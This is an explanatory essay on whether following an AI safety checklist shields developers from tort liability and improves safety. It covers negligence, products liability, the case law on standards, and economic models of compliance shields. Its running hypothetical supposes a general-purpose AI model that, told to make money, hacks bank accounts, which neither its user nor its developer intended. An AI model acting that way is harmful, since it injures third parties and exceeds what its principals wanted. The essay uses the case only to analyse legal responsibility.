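# Does following an AI safety checklist protect developers from liability, and does it make AI safer?

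## Negligence, industry standards and the ways a checklist can count in court

A safety checklist is a written list of safety steps that a developer can be checked against. It may be a voluntary framework, a technical standard or a binding regulation. Many AI companies want such checklists, and Hurwitz and Lu (2026) suggest in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that this is probably partly to protect themselves against future lawsuits. When an AI system injures someone, its developer can respond that it followed a recognised checklist. How much this defence helps depends mostly on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, each state has its own tort law, made largely by judges.

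*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company releases a general-purpose AI model and, some months later, a user tells it to make money. The model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the company intended. Suppose the account-holders sue, and the company produces an auditor's certificate and a thick file to show that it did everything on a well-known safety checklist.

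The account-holders would most likely claim negligence, which is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. They would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. Duty is seldom in dispute. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) explains that courts now define it broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Breach means that the company took less care than it should have. Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable enough result of it. The company could argue that extra precautions would have changed nothing. Choi is much less persuaded by the argument that the model is an independent actor that breaks the causal chain, since the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls. Damage usually means bodily injury or harm to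 property. Courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost profits, so the account-holders would have to show why their claim should proceed.

The checklist bears mainly on breach, so the dispute comes down to how courts decide what care was reasonable.

### Reasonable care and the habits of a trade

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of six barges in New York harbour, and the whole row broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat. But her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the federal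 appeals court in New York, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

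Applied to the bank accounts, the formula might run as follows. The developer could add a control that stops the model from logging in to any account its user does not own, at a cost of $200,000 a year. Without the control there is a 1% chance each year of a break-in that costs account-holders $50 million. P × L is then $500,000, more than B, and reasonable care requires the control. If the chance were only 0.2%, P × L would be $100,000 and the developer could leave the control out. (Strictly, B should be set against the loss that the precaution would prevent. A control that stops half the break-ins saves $250,000 in the first case, which is still more than it costs.)

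This calculation is the same whether or not the control appears on a checklist. A checklist can help with estimating the inputs, because a precaution that other firms already take is evidently feasible and has a known cost. For AI, though, the inputs are hard to estimate well. Choi notes that even for ordinary software, there is little evidence that any one way of developing it is obviously safer than another. Courts and companies therefore have reason to look for something easier to observe than P, and the obvious candidate is usual industry practice.

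Hand had dealt with that candidate fifteen years earlier. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for northern ports, each pulling three coal barges. Four other tugs with similar tows sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater on 8 March. Three of their captains testified, and the trial judge concluded that they had gone in because of radio weather reports. The Hooper and the Montrose kept going. Their captains owned radios, but the sets did not work properly, and the tug company had not supplied any. A gale caught them off New Jersey and two of the barges sank.

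No statute required a radio on tugs of this type, but two courts held the company liable, for different reasons. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the trial judge relied on a captain who said that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, which meant the company had fallen below the custom of its trade. On appeal, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found instead that only one company equipped its tugs with radios and the others left the matter to their crews. He still held the tugs responsible, because a good set cost little and gave great protection. Common practice is usually prudent practice, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and a trade may not set its own test. Otherwise, firms could lower the standard of care they owed by all taking less care.

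Hand stated a broader rule than his case required. The trade had no settled custom of sailing without radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so he could have held only that the careful owners were right. Later courts adopted the broader rule and applied it to written standards too. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court repeated that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" of negligence. Custom still counts for a good deal. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand himself left open whether a barge needed an attendant at night, and thought that if the harbour's custom was to leave barges unattended then, custom should perhaps control.

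Hurwitz and Lu argue that a jury has less reason to defer to an AI checklist written before there has been much experience with the technology than to, say, a long-established rule for railway brakes. A custom deserves respect because it reflects what a trade has learned from experience, mostly from accidents, and an early checklist contains little of that learning.

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's principle. A doctor generally meets the standard of care by doing what competent members of the profession do, and expert witnesses tell the jury what that is. Where doctors divide into schools of thought, following a minority school is enough. Courts have rarely overridden medical practice, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that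 young.

Choi argues that this deferential standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness because their practices change quickly and no single right method has emerged. Developers would still be liable for practices that everyone in the field regards as unacceptable. If courts agreed with Choi, following a checklist that most developers follow would come close to being a defence. But Hurwitz and Lu point out that the professional standard mostly protects members of self-regulating professions, who can lose their licences as well as be held liable, and nobody needs a licence to build an AI model. Unless that changes, *The T.J. Hooper* is the better guide to how a court would treat a developer.

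### Why breaking a safety rule proves more than keeping it

Legislatures can set part of the standard of care in advance. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence without further argument about what was reasonable. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of American case law that courts often draw on, applies this rule only if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it protects. Some violations are excusable, for instance if the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply or if complying would have been more dangerous.

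Driving at night without headlights is a standard example of a legal breach from which a court may infer negligence. Hurwitz and Lu contrast it with *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient sued a man who had injured her while practising medicine without a licence. New York's highest court refused to infer negligence from the missing licence because it saw no logical connection between that breach and the careless treatment she alleged. By the same reasoning, failing to file a required report would probably not by itself make an AI developer negligent towards someone injured by a badly tested model.

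Complying with a safety statute does not prove that someone took reasonable care. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog obeys the statute and may still be driving far too fast. A safety statute names some precautions, written in advance for ordinary conditions. Skipping one of them can be enough to establish fault, but the actual situation may call for others as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat an AI company's regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has specified otherwise. They add that failing to follow even a voluntary industry standard is strong evidence of negligence. By default, then, ignoring a checklist raises a developer's legal risk more than following it lowers that risk.

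### Defective products and section 4

A claimant can also try suing under strict products liability, which makes a seller pay for the harm a defective product causes even if the seller was careful. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law, divides defects into three categories: manufacturing defects, which are departures from the intended design, such as a cracked weld; design defects, which affect every unit; and inadequate instructions or warnings. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts weigh its danger against the cost of making the product safer. This is close to the Hand formula, but applied to a product instead of someone's conduct.

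Whether an AI model is a "product" for this purpose is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts had most often held that software is not a product, except where it came inside a physical product.

Section 4 of the products Restatement, like negligence law, gives more weight to breaking a safety rule than to following one. In design and warning claims, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court or jury properly considers its compliance but may still find a defect. The official comments allow an exception, under which a judge may rule that a compliant product is not defective if the rule is recent, addresses the specific issue in the lawsuit, and came out of a full, fair and expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if the manufacturer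 got its approval by misleading the regulator or withholding information.

Section 4 covers only statutes and regulations. A voluntary AI framework is neither, so a developer using one cannot claim even the modest treatment section 4 provides and has to offer the framework as ordinary evidence of good practice.

### Five possible effects of compliance

Courts and legislatures are free to give compliance more weight than these default rules do, or less. The possible effects run from weakest to strongest, as seen by the developer:

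| Effect of compliance | What happens in the lawsuit | What the injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded evidence | The jury never hears that the firm or product complied | Argue the case as if no checklist existed |
| Admissible evidence | The jury hears it and decides how much it matters | Persuade the jury that the care or the product fell short anyway |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court treats the firm as careful, or the product as sound, until someone proves otherwise | Bring evidence that overturns the presumption |
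| Complete defence | The claim fails once the firm proves that it complied | Dispute that the firm really complied |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state-law claim | Look for a claim that federal law leaves standing |

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude evidence that a product met safety standards. Michael Sullivan fell through a mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed, and he argued that a user could accidentally turn the platform's locking pins out of place. The manufacturer's expert was ready to testify that the design met federal workplace-safety rules and the standards of ANSI, a private American standards body, but the judge kept this testimony from the jury. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether the federal safety agency inspects every product, and the judge told them not to consider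 the agency at all. When they asked to examine a sample scaffold, defence counsel covered its certification stickers with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

The Supreme Court upheld the verdict, with two justices dissenting. Three of the four justices in the majority reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, while proof of compliance shows only how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards body would think. The manufacturer could still present the physical features that made the scaffold compliant, but not the approval itself. The manufacturer argued that the approval helps lay jurors who would otherwise have to guess how to balance safety against cost, and the jurors' own question gives that argument some support. Few states follow Pennsylvania. The defendants counted at least 45 that admit such evidence, though Sullivan disputed how far some of those decisions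 went. Even in Pennsylvania, the rule concerns claims about defective design. The manufacturer's care would have been directly relevant to Sullivan's negligence claim, but he withdrew that claim at trial.

Admissible evidence is the ordinary position elsewhere, in negligence and products cases alike. Judges often tell juries that compliance is meaningful but not conclusive.

A rebuttable presumption that the firm was careful may add little in a negligence case, because the injured person already has to prove that the firm was careless. The presumption changes the outcome only if it requires stronger or more specific proof than they would have needed anyway, or if it impresses the jury. Its wording therefore matters a great deal.

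A firm that claims a complete defence must prove that it met the conditions. The main question at trial is then whether the firm did what the checklist required, rather than whether it was careful enough, and a vague checklist makes that hard to settle. Such defences normally come from a statute. Preemption, which defeats a state claim however strong the evidence of carelessness, is clearest when a federal statute expressly displaces state claims, but courts can also infer it from a conflict between federal and state law. Hurwitz and Lu stress that preemption is exceptional and that detailed federal regulation does not by itself displace state lawsuits. The decisions on cars, medical devices and medicines show how much can depend on the wording of a statute or the type of federal approval.

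### Process checklists and performance checklists

How much compliance counts in court also depends on what the checklist measures. A performance checklist sets requirements for the product, such as the load a scaffold must hold or the distance within which a car must stop. A process checklist sets tasks for the organisation, such as naming a responsible manager, assessing risks and keeping records. A firm can complete every item on a process checklist and still sell a dangerous product, because it may have misjudged the risks.

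The two documents mentioned most often in AI law are both process checklists. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for the management system an organisation uses to govern its AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it. Choi observes that the NIST framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on reliable ways to measure the risks.

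Proof that a developer followed either document is therefore evidence of how the developer behaved. That evidence is relevant in a negligence case, though the jury must still decide whether the developer should have taken the particular precaution that would have prevented the harm. It counts for much less in a claim that the product itself was defective. The justices in *Sullivan* made a similar point about the scaffold standards, which in their view governed what employers and manufacturers do and proved nothing about the scaffold itself.

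The paperwork can also help the injured person, who has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A process checklist typically requires the developer to write down the harms it foresees. If the file in the bank-account case lists unauthorised logins as a known risk but records no control against them, the account-holders' lawyers will want to show it to the jury as evidence that the developer foresaw the harm.

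## What courts did with standards in 107 technology cases

The default rules leave judges and juries plenty of discretion. To see how they use it, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that combined phrases such as "industry standard" and "safer alternative design" with words for liability. They kept the 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. Most of the cases they describe involve physical equipment such as ladders, forklifts and trucks. They conclude that complying with a standard almost never settles whether a defendant is liable, and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable.

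Hurwitz and Lu do not report how often compliant defendants won, and they warn that their collection is not comprehensive and mixes cases from states with different rules. It also contains only reported decisions. Compliance can protect a manufacturer without producing one, as when a lawyer turns away an injured client because the manufacturer met every standard, or the client accepts a small settlement for that reason. Compliance may therefore protect companies more than these cases show.

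Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that ChatGPT did part of the work. People found and summarised the cases and outlined the analysis. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft, which Hurwitz and Lu revised. They asked the model whether it was making anything up and told it to find a false citation in its own output. At least one error remains in the footnotes, where "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co." merges two unrelated cases. Each citation needs checking, but the main finding agrees with the Restatement and with most of the opinions discussed below.

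### Seven questions about a standard

Hurwitz and Lu draw seven questions from the cases, starting with what kind of claim the injured person is making. In *Church Insurance v. Trippe* (2005), a federal court in New York explained that industry standards are largely irrelevant to a claim that one unit was made incorrectly, because the jury only has to compare that unit with its intended design. If the claim is that the design itself was bad, the court said, standards can help show whether it was reasonably safe and whether a better one was feasible.

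Parties usually offer a standard as evidence of care or carelessness, but it can also show that a company misled people. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), experts were ready to testify that a company had promoted its compliance with standards from ASTM, an American standards body, without testing for it. The judge allowed this evidence on both the negligence and the warranty claims. An AI company runs the same risk if it advertises its use of a framework that it doesn't follow.

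Courts also consider who wrote the standard. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal judge in Georgia thought ISO's process for developing standards made them trustworthy, and let the jury treat them as one factor among several. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court was more skeptical of an ANSI standard because it was meant for voluntary use and there were doubts about whether its committee represented a broad enough range of people.

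Even a respected standard may not apply to the defendant or to the risk that caused the injury. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* (2015), an expert tried to judge a manufacturer by federal workplace rules on machine guards. The judge excluded that part of the analysis because the rules apply to employers and nothing showed that they reflected normal practice among manufacturers, but accepted the part based on a standard from ASME, a mechanical engineering society. Hurwitz and Lu expect many such disputes over AI, because one company may train a model, another may build an application on it and a third may use the application. A framework written for one of these companies may fit the others badly.

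A standard's publication date also affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Supreme Court of Mississippi held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an injured person's expert rely on a later standard to show that a more stable machine had been feasible. This distinction will come up often with AI because developers update their systems constantly. An injured person will point to a new safeguard as proof that the developer could have added it earlier, and the developer will object that this punishes it for improving its system.

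Many disputes over standards take place before the jury hears any evidence. In federal court, a judge must first decide whether an expert's method is reliable, and applying a recognised standard, rather than just mentioning one, can help to show that it is. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), a federal judge in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in his report but never applied them. Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often courts treat a standard mainly as a question of evidence, asking whether it would help or mislead the jury.

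A statute can also give a standard extra force. *Mutual Insurance v. Royal Appliance* (2004) involved a Michigan law under which a manufacturer is presumed not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standards. The product qualified for this presumption partly because the federal workplace-safety agency had adopted standards from UL, a private testing organisation. The injured side could still rebut the presumption. Michigan went further for medicines, making federal approval close to a complete defence.

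### Does compliance describe the product or its maker?

The courts disagreed most sharply about strict liability. In the scaffold case, *Sullivan v. Werner*, three justices of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania relied on section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older summary of the law that Pennsylvania still follows. Under section 402A, a seller is liable for a dangerously defective product even if it "has exercised all possible care". The justices reasoned that because perfect care is no defence, evidence of care can only distract the jury. They also thought a standards body's approval was irrelevant to the factors the jury had to weigh, which were the likelihood and seriousness of an injury and the feasibility and cost of a safer design.

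California allows similar evidence for a limited purpose. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018), the state's Supreme Court considered a crash on a wet mountain road. William Kim had swerved in his 2005 Toyota pickup, gone over the edge and been left quadriplegic. He argued that the truck was defective because stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help the driver keep control, was only an optional extra. An expert estimated that fitting it as standard would have cost $300 to $350 per truck. Toyota's product planning manager testified that no competitor offered it on 2005 pickups, even as an option. But the manager also said that it was already standard on some Toyota sport-utility vehicles, and that a Toyota engineer had recommended making it standard on this truck. The jury found for Toyota.

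Kruger held that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by using its competitors' practices to show that it behaved reasonably. The jury may still consider those practices as evidence about the design, because competitors who decided against a feature may have done their own research on its costs and benefits. This evidence cannot settle the case, since the whole industry may have lagged, as Hand warned in *The T.J. Hooper*. The judge may exclude it if its link to the design is too weak. If the other side asks, the judge must tell jurors how they may and may not use it.

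Two of the judges agreed with the result but had reservations. Judge Dato compared this kind of evidence to a Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval, a consumer-magazine endorsement, presented without any testimony about the criteria for getting one. Jurors would have to guess whether the other manufacturers had really weighed the risks. (*Kim* concerned what competitors did, not a written standard, but Kim's side accepted that technical standards could be legitimate evidence if good research lay behind them.)

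In the third case, *David Covell v. Bell Sports Inc* (Aldisert, 2011), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict for a bicycle helmet manufacturer. According to Justia's summary, *Covell v. Bell Sports Inc* (2011), experts for both sides agreed that the helmet fully met the federal safety standard, and the trial judge let the jury take this into account. The appeals court reasoned that compliance was relevant to whether the helmet was defective because the standard "sets forth detailed rules for impact resistance and testing", as quoted by the law firm Burns White.

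The federal court in *Covell* was applying Pennsylvania law, although Hurwitz and Lu present the case as an example of how other jurisdictions differ from Pennsylvania. According to the legal blog Tort Talk (2011), the court based its decision on a prediction that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court would adopt the newer products Restatement, which allows compliance evidence. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt it in 2014. *Covell* is therefore no longer a reliable guide to Pennsylvania law, though courts elsewhere may still find its reasoning persuasive.

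I think the case for admitting evidence of compliance is stronger for a product like the helmet, because passing an impact test is a fact about the helmet and not just about its manufacturer's behaviour. Under the Pennsylvania justices' approach, jurors could hear the test result but not the approval. Most of them wouldn't know what a good result looks like without the standard to compare it with.

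The usefulness of that comparison depends on the quality of the standard. Justice Donohue, who supplied the fourth vote in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the scaffold's manufacturer had never put the standard before the trial judge, so nobody could tell what its drafters had considered. She gave the ANSI standard for ladders as an example, using findings from another lawsuit. An institute of ladder manufacturers and suppliers funded that standard. No interest group could hold more than a third of the seats on the drafting committee, but manufacturers checked their own compliance on an "honor system", and the standard drew on designs already in use. Compliance with such a standard may show only that a manufacturer did what its competitors were doing.

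Donohue allowed that a standard might be admissible if the manufacturer could connect it to something the jury has to weigh. The law firm Spilman notes that the other three justices' broader ruling may not be binding precedent, because they needed her vote. Her approach seems the most useful of the three to me, because it makes admission depend on what the particular standard measures. An AI developer could meet her requirement more easily with results from a demanding test of the behaviour that caused the harm, such as unauthorised logins, than with a general certificate.

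Chief Justice Todd, dissenting in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, objected on different grounds. Pennsylvania lets injured people show that a product broke a standard, so she thought it unfair to stop manufacturers from showing that theirs met one. She also argued that the product and the manufacturer's conduct are largely inseparable in design cases, and noted that Montana was the only other state to exclude evidence of compliance. Dato had answered a similar fairness argument in *Kim* by reasoning that when a product lacks a feature that others have, this shows a safer design was possible, while compliance cannot prove that a design has no defect. Dato is right if "prove" means settle the question, but compliance can still be useful evidence because passing a demanding test makes some defects less likely.

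### When a company's own policy counts against it

Many AI developers write their own safety policies, and a court may treat these as standards too. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal court in Michigan considered a power company's internal standards relevant, but not decisive, in judging whether it had taken due care. Hurwitz and Lu also cite a Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), to support the point that breaking one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases the risk.

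Suppose the developer in the bank-account case had a policy of testing every model for two weeks before release, and released this one after three days. The account-holders could use the policy to argue that the developer knew longer testing was feasible and thought it necessary. They would still have to show that cutting the testing short contributed to the harm, for instance because the full two weeks would probably have revealed the hacking.

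A company's policy can also bring outside standards into a case. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), a manufacturer's internal documents referred to federal workplace rules and ANSI standards. Hurwitz and Lu read the case as suggesting that such references can show that the company considered the standards relevant, even if it disputes that they formally applied. An AI developer that cites the NIST framework throughout its internal documents may find it hard to argue later that the framework was irrelevant to its product.

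Turning a policy into a legal duty is harder. Claimants argue that the company voluntarily took on a responsibility and must carry it out with care. Courts usually require more than a promise to follow best practice. Either someone must have relied on the promise, or the company's conduct must have increased the risk. In the *Syngenta* corn litigation (2017), where the claimants sought compensation for purely financial losses, a federal court in Kansas rejected the argument that the seed company had taken on a duty by committing to follow an industry policy.

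A bank would have a better argument if an AI developer promised to block unauthorised logins and the bank relied on that promise and switched off its own checks, leaving its customers less protected than before. A general statement on the developer's website that it takes safety seriously would probably not be enough.

These rules give companies some reason to write vague policies, because it is hard to prove that anyone broke one. But a vague policy is also weak evidence that the company was careful.

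### Why early AI standards will probably serve as evidence

Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will at first use AI standards mostly as evidence. Experts will rely on them to explain what competent development looks like, to show that a precaution was feasible, and to assess a company's warnings and internal controls. Courts are unlikely to let compliance with a standard settle a case unless a statute requires it.

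Their main reason is that AI standards are not based on experience with accidents. Railways followed the more usual order, in which accidents come before standards. Railway accidents were already producing lawsuits in the mid-nineteenth century, before courts had formal codes to consult. Industry associations later wrote standards for couplers and brakes, and federal law had incorporated them by the early twentieth century. Hurwitz and Lu admit in a footnote that their general claim, that standards usually become legally important later in a technology's development, is an untested intuition.

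The paper compares AI standards to X-rays. Doctors worried that X-ray images would influence juries too much, but courts admitted them as evidence from 1897 and came to require experts to explain them. An AI standard could similarly sway jurors, who may mistake an official-looking framework for the law itself.

Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives compliance much more weight, arguing that following widely adopted standards such as those from NIST and ISO can prove "dispositive in most strict liability cases relating to AI". The article's main support is that most states let juries hear about industry standards. But in *Kim*, the court allowed such evidence while ruling that it could not decide the case. Hurwitz and Lu's prediction fits the case law better.

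The paper also describes some pressure on courts to give compliance more weight. Jurors may struggle to judge an AI company's precautions without a reference point, and courts could be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough. Litigating compliance with a process standard would also be slow and expensive, because the two sides would have to examine the company's records and audit trails to establish what it did. The paper's prediction covers only the near term. Courts may give a particular framework more weight if customers, insurers and regulators begin to require it.

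## How a compliance shield changes what a developer spends on safety

Courts rarely treat a checklist as decisive, but a legislature can require them to. A compliance shield is a law that reduces or removes liability for developers that follow a checklist. Supporters hope it will persuade more developers to follow the list, while critics fear that developers will then do only what the list requires. Either can happen, depending largely on how much of the harm a developer would expect to pay for without the shield.

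### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or making payments. The numbers in this example are invented. Without precautions, the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $1 billion, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. Following a safety checklist costs $2 million a year and cuts the expected harm to $10 million. A further step that isn't on the checklist, such as a second system that reviews every payment before it goes out, costs another $3 million and cuts the expected harm to $4 million.

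Society does best if the developer takes both steps. Precautions and remaining harm then cost $9 million a year, compared with $12 million with the checklist alone and $20 million with neither. The further step costs $3 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would find a developer negligent for skipping it.

The developer, however, counts only the share of the harm it expects to pay for. Let q be that share for a careless developer. If every victim sued, won and collected in full, q would be 1. If victims win half the time and the developer can afford 60% of what it owes them, q is 0.3.

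Under ordinary negligence, a developer that takes both steps is not liable for the $4 million of harm that remains. If compliance is a complete defence, a developer that follows the checklist pays nothing for the harm it causes. A weaker shield, such as a presumption that a compliant developer was careful, might halve what that developer expects to pay. The yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are:

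| Developer's choice | Cost to society | Developer's cost: ordinary negligence | Developer's cost: presumption | Developer's cost: complete defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20q | 20q | 20q |
| Checklist only | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 10q | 2 + 5q | 2 |
| Both steps | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The developer chooses whichever option costs least. Under ordinary negligence, the checklist becomes cheaper than doing nothing when q is above 0.2 (2 + 10q < 20q), and taking both steps becomes cheaper than the checklist alone when q is above 0.3 (5 < 2 + 10q). With a complete defence, the checklist costs $2 million whatever q is, so the developer follows it once q passes 0.1 but never has a financial reason to spend the other $3 million on the further step. With the presumption, the developer follows the checklist once q passes about 0.13 and adds the further step only once q passes 0.6.

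| q | Ordinary negligence | Presumption | Complete defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 0.13 | Nothing | Nothing | Checklist |
| 0.13 to 0.2 | Nothing | Checklist | Checklist |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Both steps | Checklist | Checklist |
| Above 0.6 | Both steps | Both steps | Checklist |

The complete defence raises safety when q is between 0.1 and 0.2 and lowers it when q is above 0.3. Each developer that starts following the checklist saves society $8 million a year, while each one that drops the further step costs society $3 million. A shield can therefore be worthwhile even if the developers it makes less safe outnumber those it makes safer. If q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the complete defence would raise the average cost to society from $11.5 million to $12.8 million. If q were spread evenly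 between 0 and 0.3, it would lower the average from about $17.3 million to $14.7 million.

### Requiring the checklist and keeping the lawsuits

A legislature could instead make the checklist compulsory and leave negligence law alone. Developers with a q below 0.3 would then follow only the checklist, and the others would take both steps. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost to society would fall to $9.9 million, which is lower than under either shield but doesn't include the cost of inspections.

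Economists reached a similar conclusion long before anyone applied it to AI. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered injurers who each know how much harm they might cause and a regulator who knows how that harm varies across the whole group but cannot tell which injurer is which. The regulator has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Lawsuits adjust to each injurer's risk, but two things weaken them: victims may not sue, and injurers may not have enough money to pay. An injurer facing only lawsuits chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

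x + p(x) × s × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, s the chance of a lawsuit, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. The q in the AI example combines s with the limit on assets.

In Shavell's numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation worked alone, the best standard would require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If injurers also face a 90% chance of a lawsuit and have assets of $80,000, the best standard is $70. That standard affects only those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit already leads the rest to spend more. With a 50% chance of a lawsuit and assets of $60,000, the threat of a lawsuit leads no one to spend more than the standard requires, and the best standard is again $86.12.

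The $70 standard works only because lawsuits lead the most dangerous injurers to spend more than $70. If a legislature made compliance with the standard a complete defence, those injurers would spend only $70. In the case with weak lawsuits, the same defence would not reduce safety, because nobody was spending more than the standard required.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favoured using both regulation and liability, but for a different reason. In their model, firms can pay all damages and every victim sues, but firms don't know how much care a court will demand. They found that a regulator should set its standard below the ideal level of care if firms also face negligence claims. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. The working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) adds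 that the standard should equal the ideal level only when firms cannot be held liable.

A complete defence puts compliant developers in that position, so the checklist should contain every worthwhile precaution. In the AI example, that includes the further step. The developer's three options would then cost it 20q, 2 + 10q and 5, the same as under ordinary negligence. So if courts make no mistakes, a complete defence changes behaviour only if the checklist requires less than reasonable care.

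Most checklists do ask for less, and Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives a reason why they should. Suppose that checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, and that sprinklers cut the risk of a fire to 1%. An inspector spends $500 on every restaurant, but a court checks only after a fire, so it spends an average of $5 per restaurant. Courts can therefore examine many more precautions than inspectors can for the same money. If a fire code doesn't mention oily rags in closets, regulators may have left that risk to the courts rather than judged it safe. If following the code were a complete defence, neither regulators nor courts would then deal with the risk.

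### Better methods that are not on the list

The further step in the example adds to the checklist, but a shield can also discourage a developer from inventing a replacement for part of it. Suppose a new method costs the same $2 million as the checklist but cuts the expected harm to $6 million instead of $10 million. A developer that switches loses the complete defence and may have to pay for some of the $6 million, while one that stays with the checklist pays for none of the $10 million.

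In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), Parchomovsky and Stein made this argument about industry custom. They imagined a doctor who invents a way of stabilising patients with back injuries. It leaves 2% of patients with permanent damage, while the customary treatment leaves 5% and costs the same. Doctors who use the customary treatment may defeat every lawsuit, while those who use the better one may have to compensate every patient it fails. Parchomovsky and Stein concluded that relying on custom taxes innovators, subsidises imitators and steers research towards small improvements on existing methods.

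The example is most convincing for medicine, where following custom is usually enough to avoid liability. In an ordinary negligence case, an AI developer with good test results could defend using a better method than the customary one, because after *The T.J. Hooper* neither following custom nor departing from it settles whether the developer was negligent. A statute that made one checklist a complete defence would bring AI closer to medicine.

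Parchomovsky and Stein acknowledge that custom makes cases easier to decide and more predictable, but think innovation is far more valuable. They propose either ending the special treatment of custom or giving innovations the same status. A shield could do the second by also protecting developers that prove their own method is at least as safe as the listed one. But proving it would cost money, and courts or regulators would have to judge the evidence.

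### Why AI developers may expect to pay for little of the harm

A shield looks better when q is low, and several features of AI lower q. One is that an accident may cost more than the developer owns. A company with $200 million in assets can pay at most a fifth of a $1 billion loss, so its q for such an accident cannot exceed 0.2. If victims also have only a 50% chance of winning, that limit falls to 0.1. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that for wealthy companies this problem arises only with very large catastrophes. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm.

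Inability to pay can also give a company a reason to spend more on precautions. If the company expects an accident to bankrupt it, some of the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so precautions cost the owners less than they seem to. Trout considers this effect less important for unlikely catastrophes, since the company will probably survive and keep whatever it saved on precautions.

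Proving who caused the harm is another obstacle. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes the difficulties facing people who relied on bad legal advice from an AI system. Many providers' terms of service try to exclude liability. Showing why an opaque system failed requires expensive experts and access to the provider's records. Users also need a lawyer to sue, and they often chose an AI adviser because they couldn't afford one. Those who do sue may accept a small settlement because they can't afford a trial, which lowers q further.

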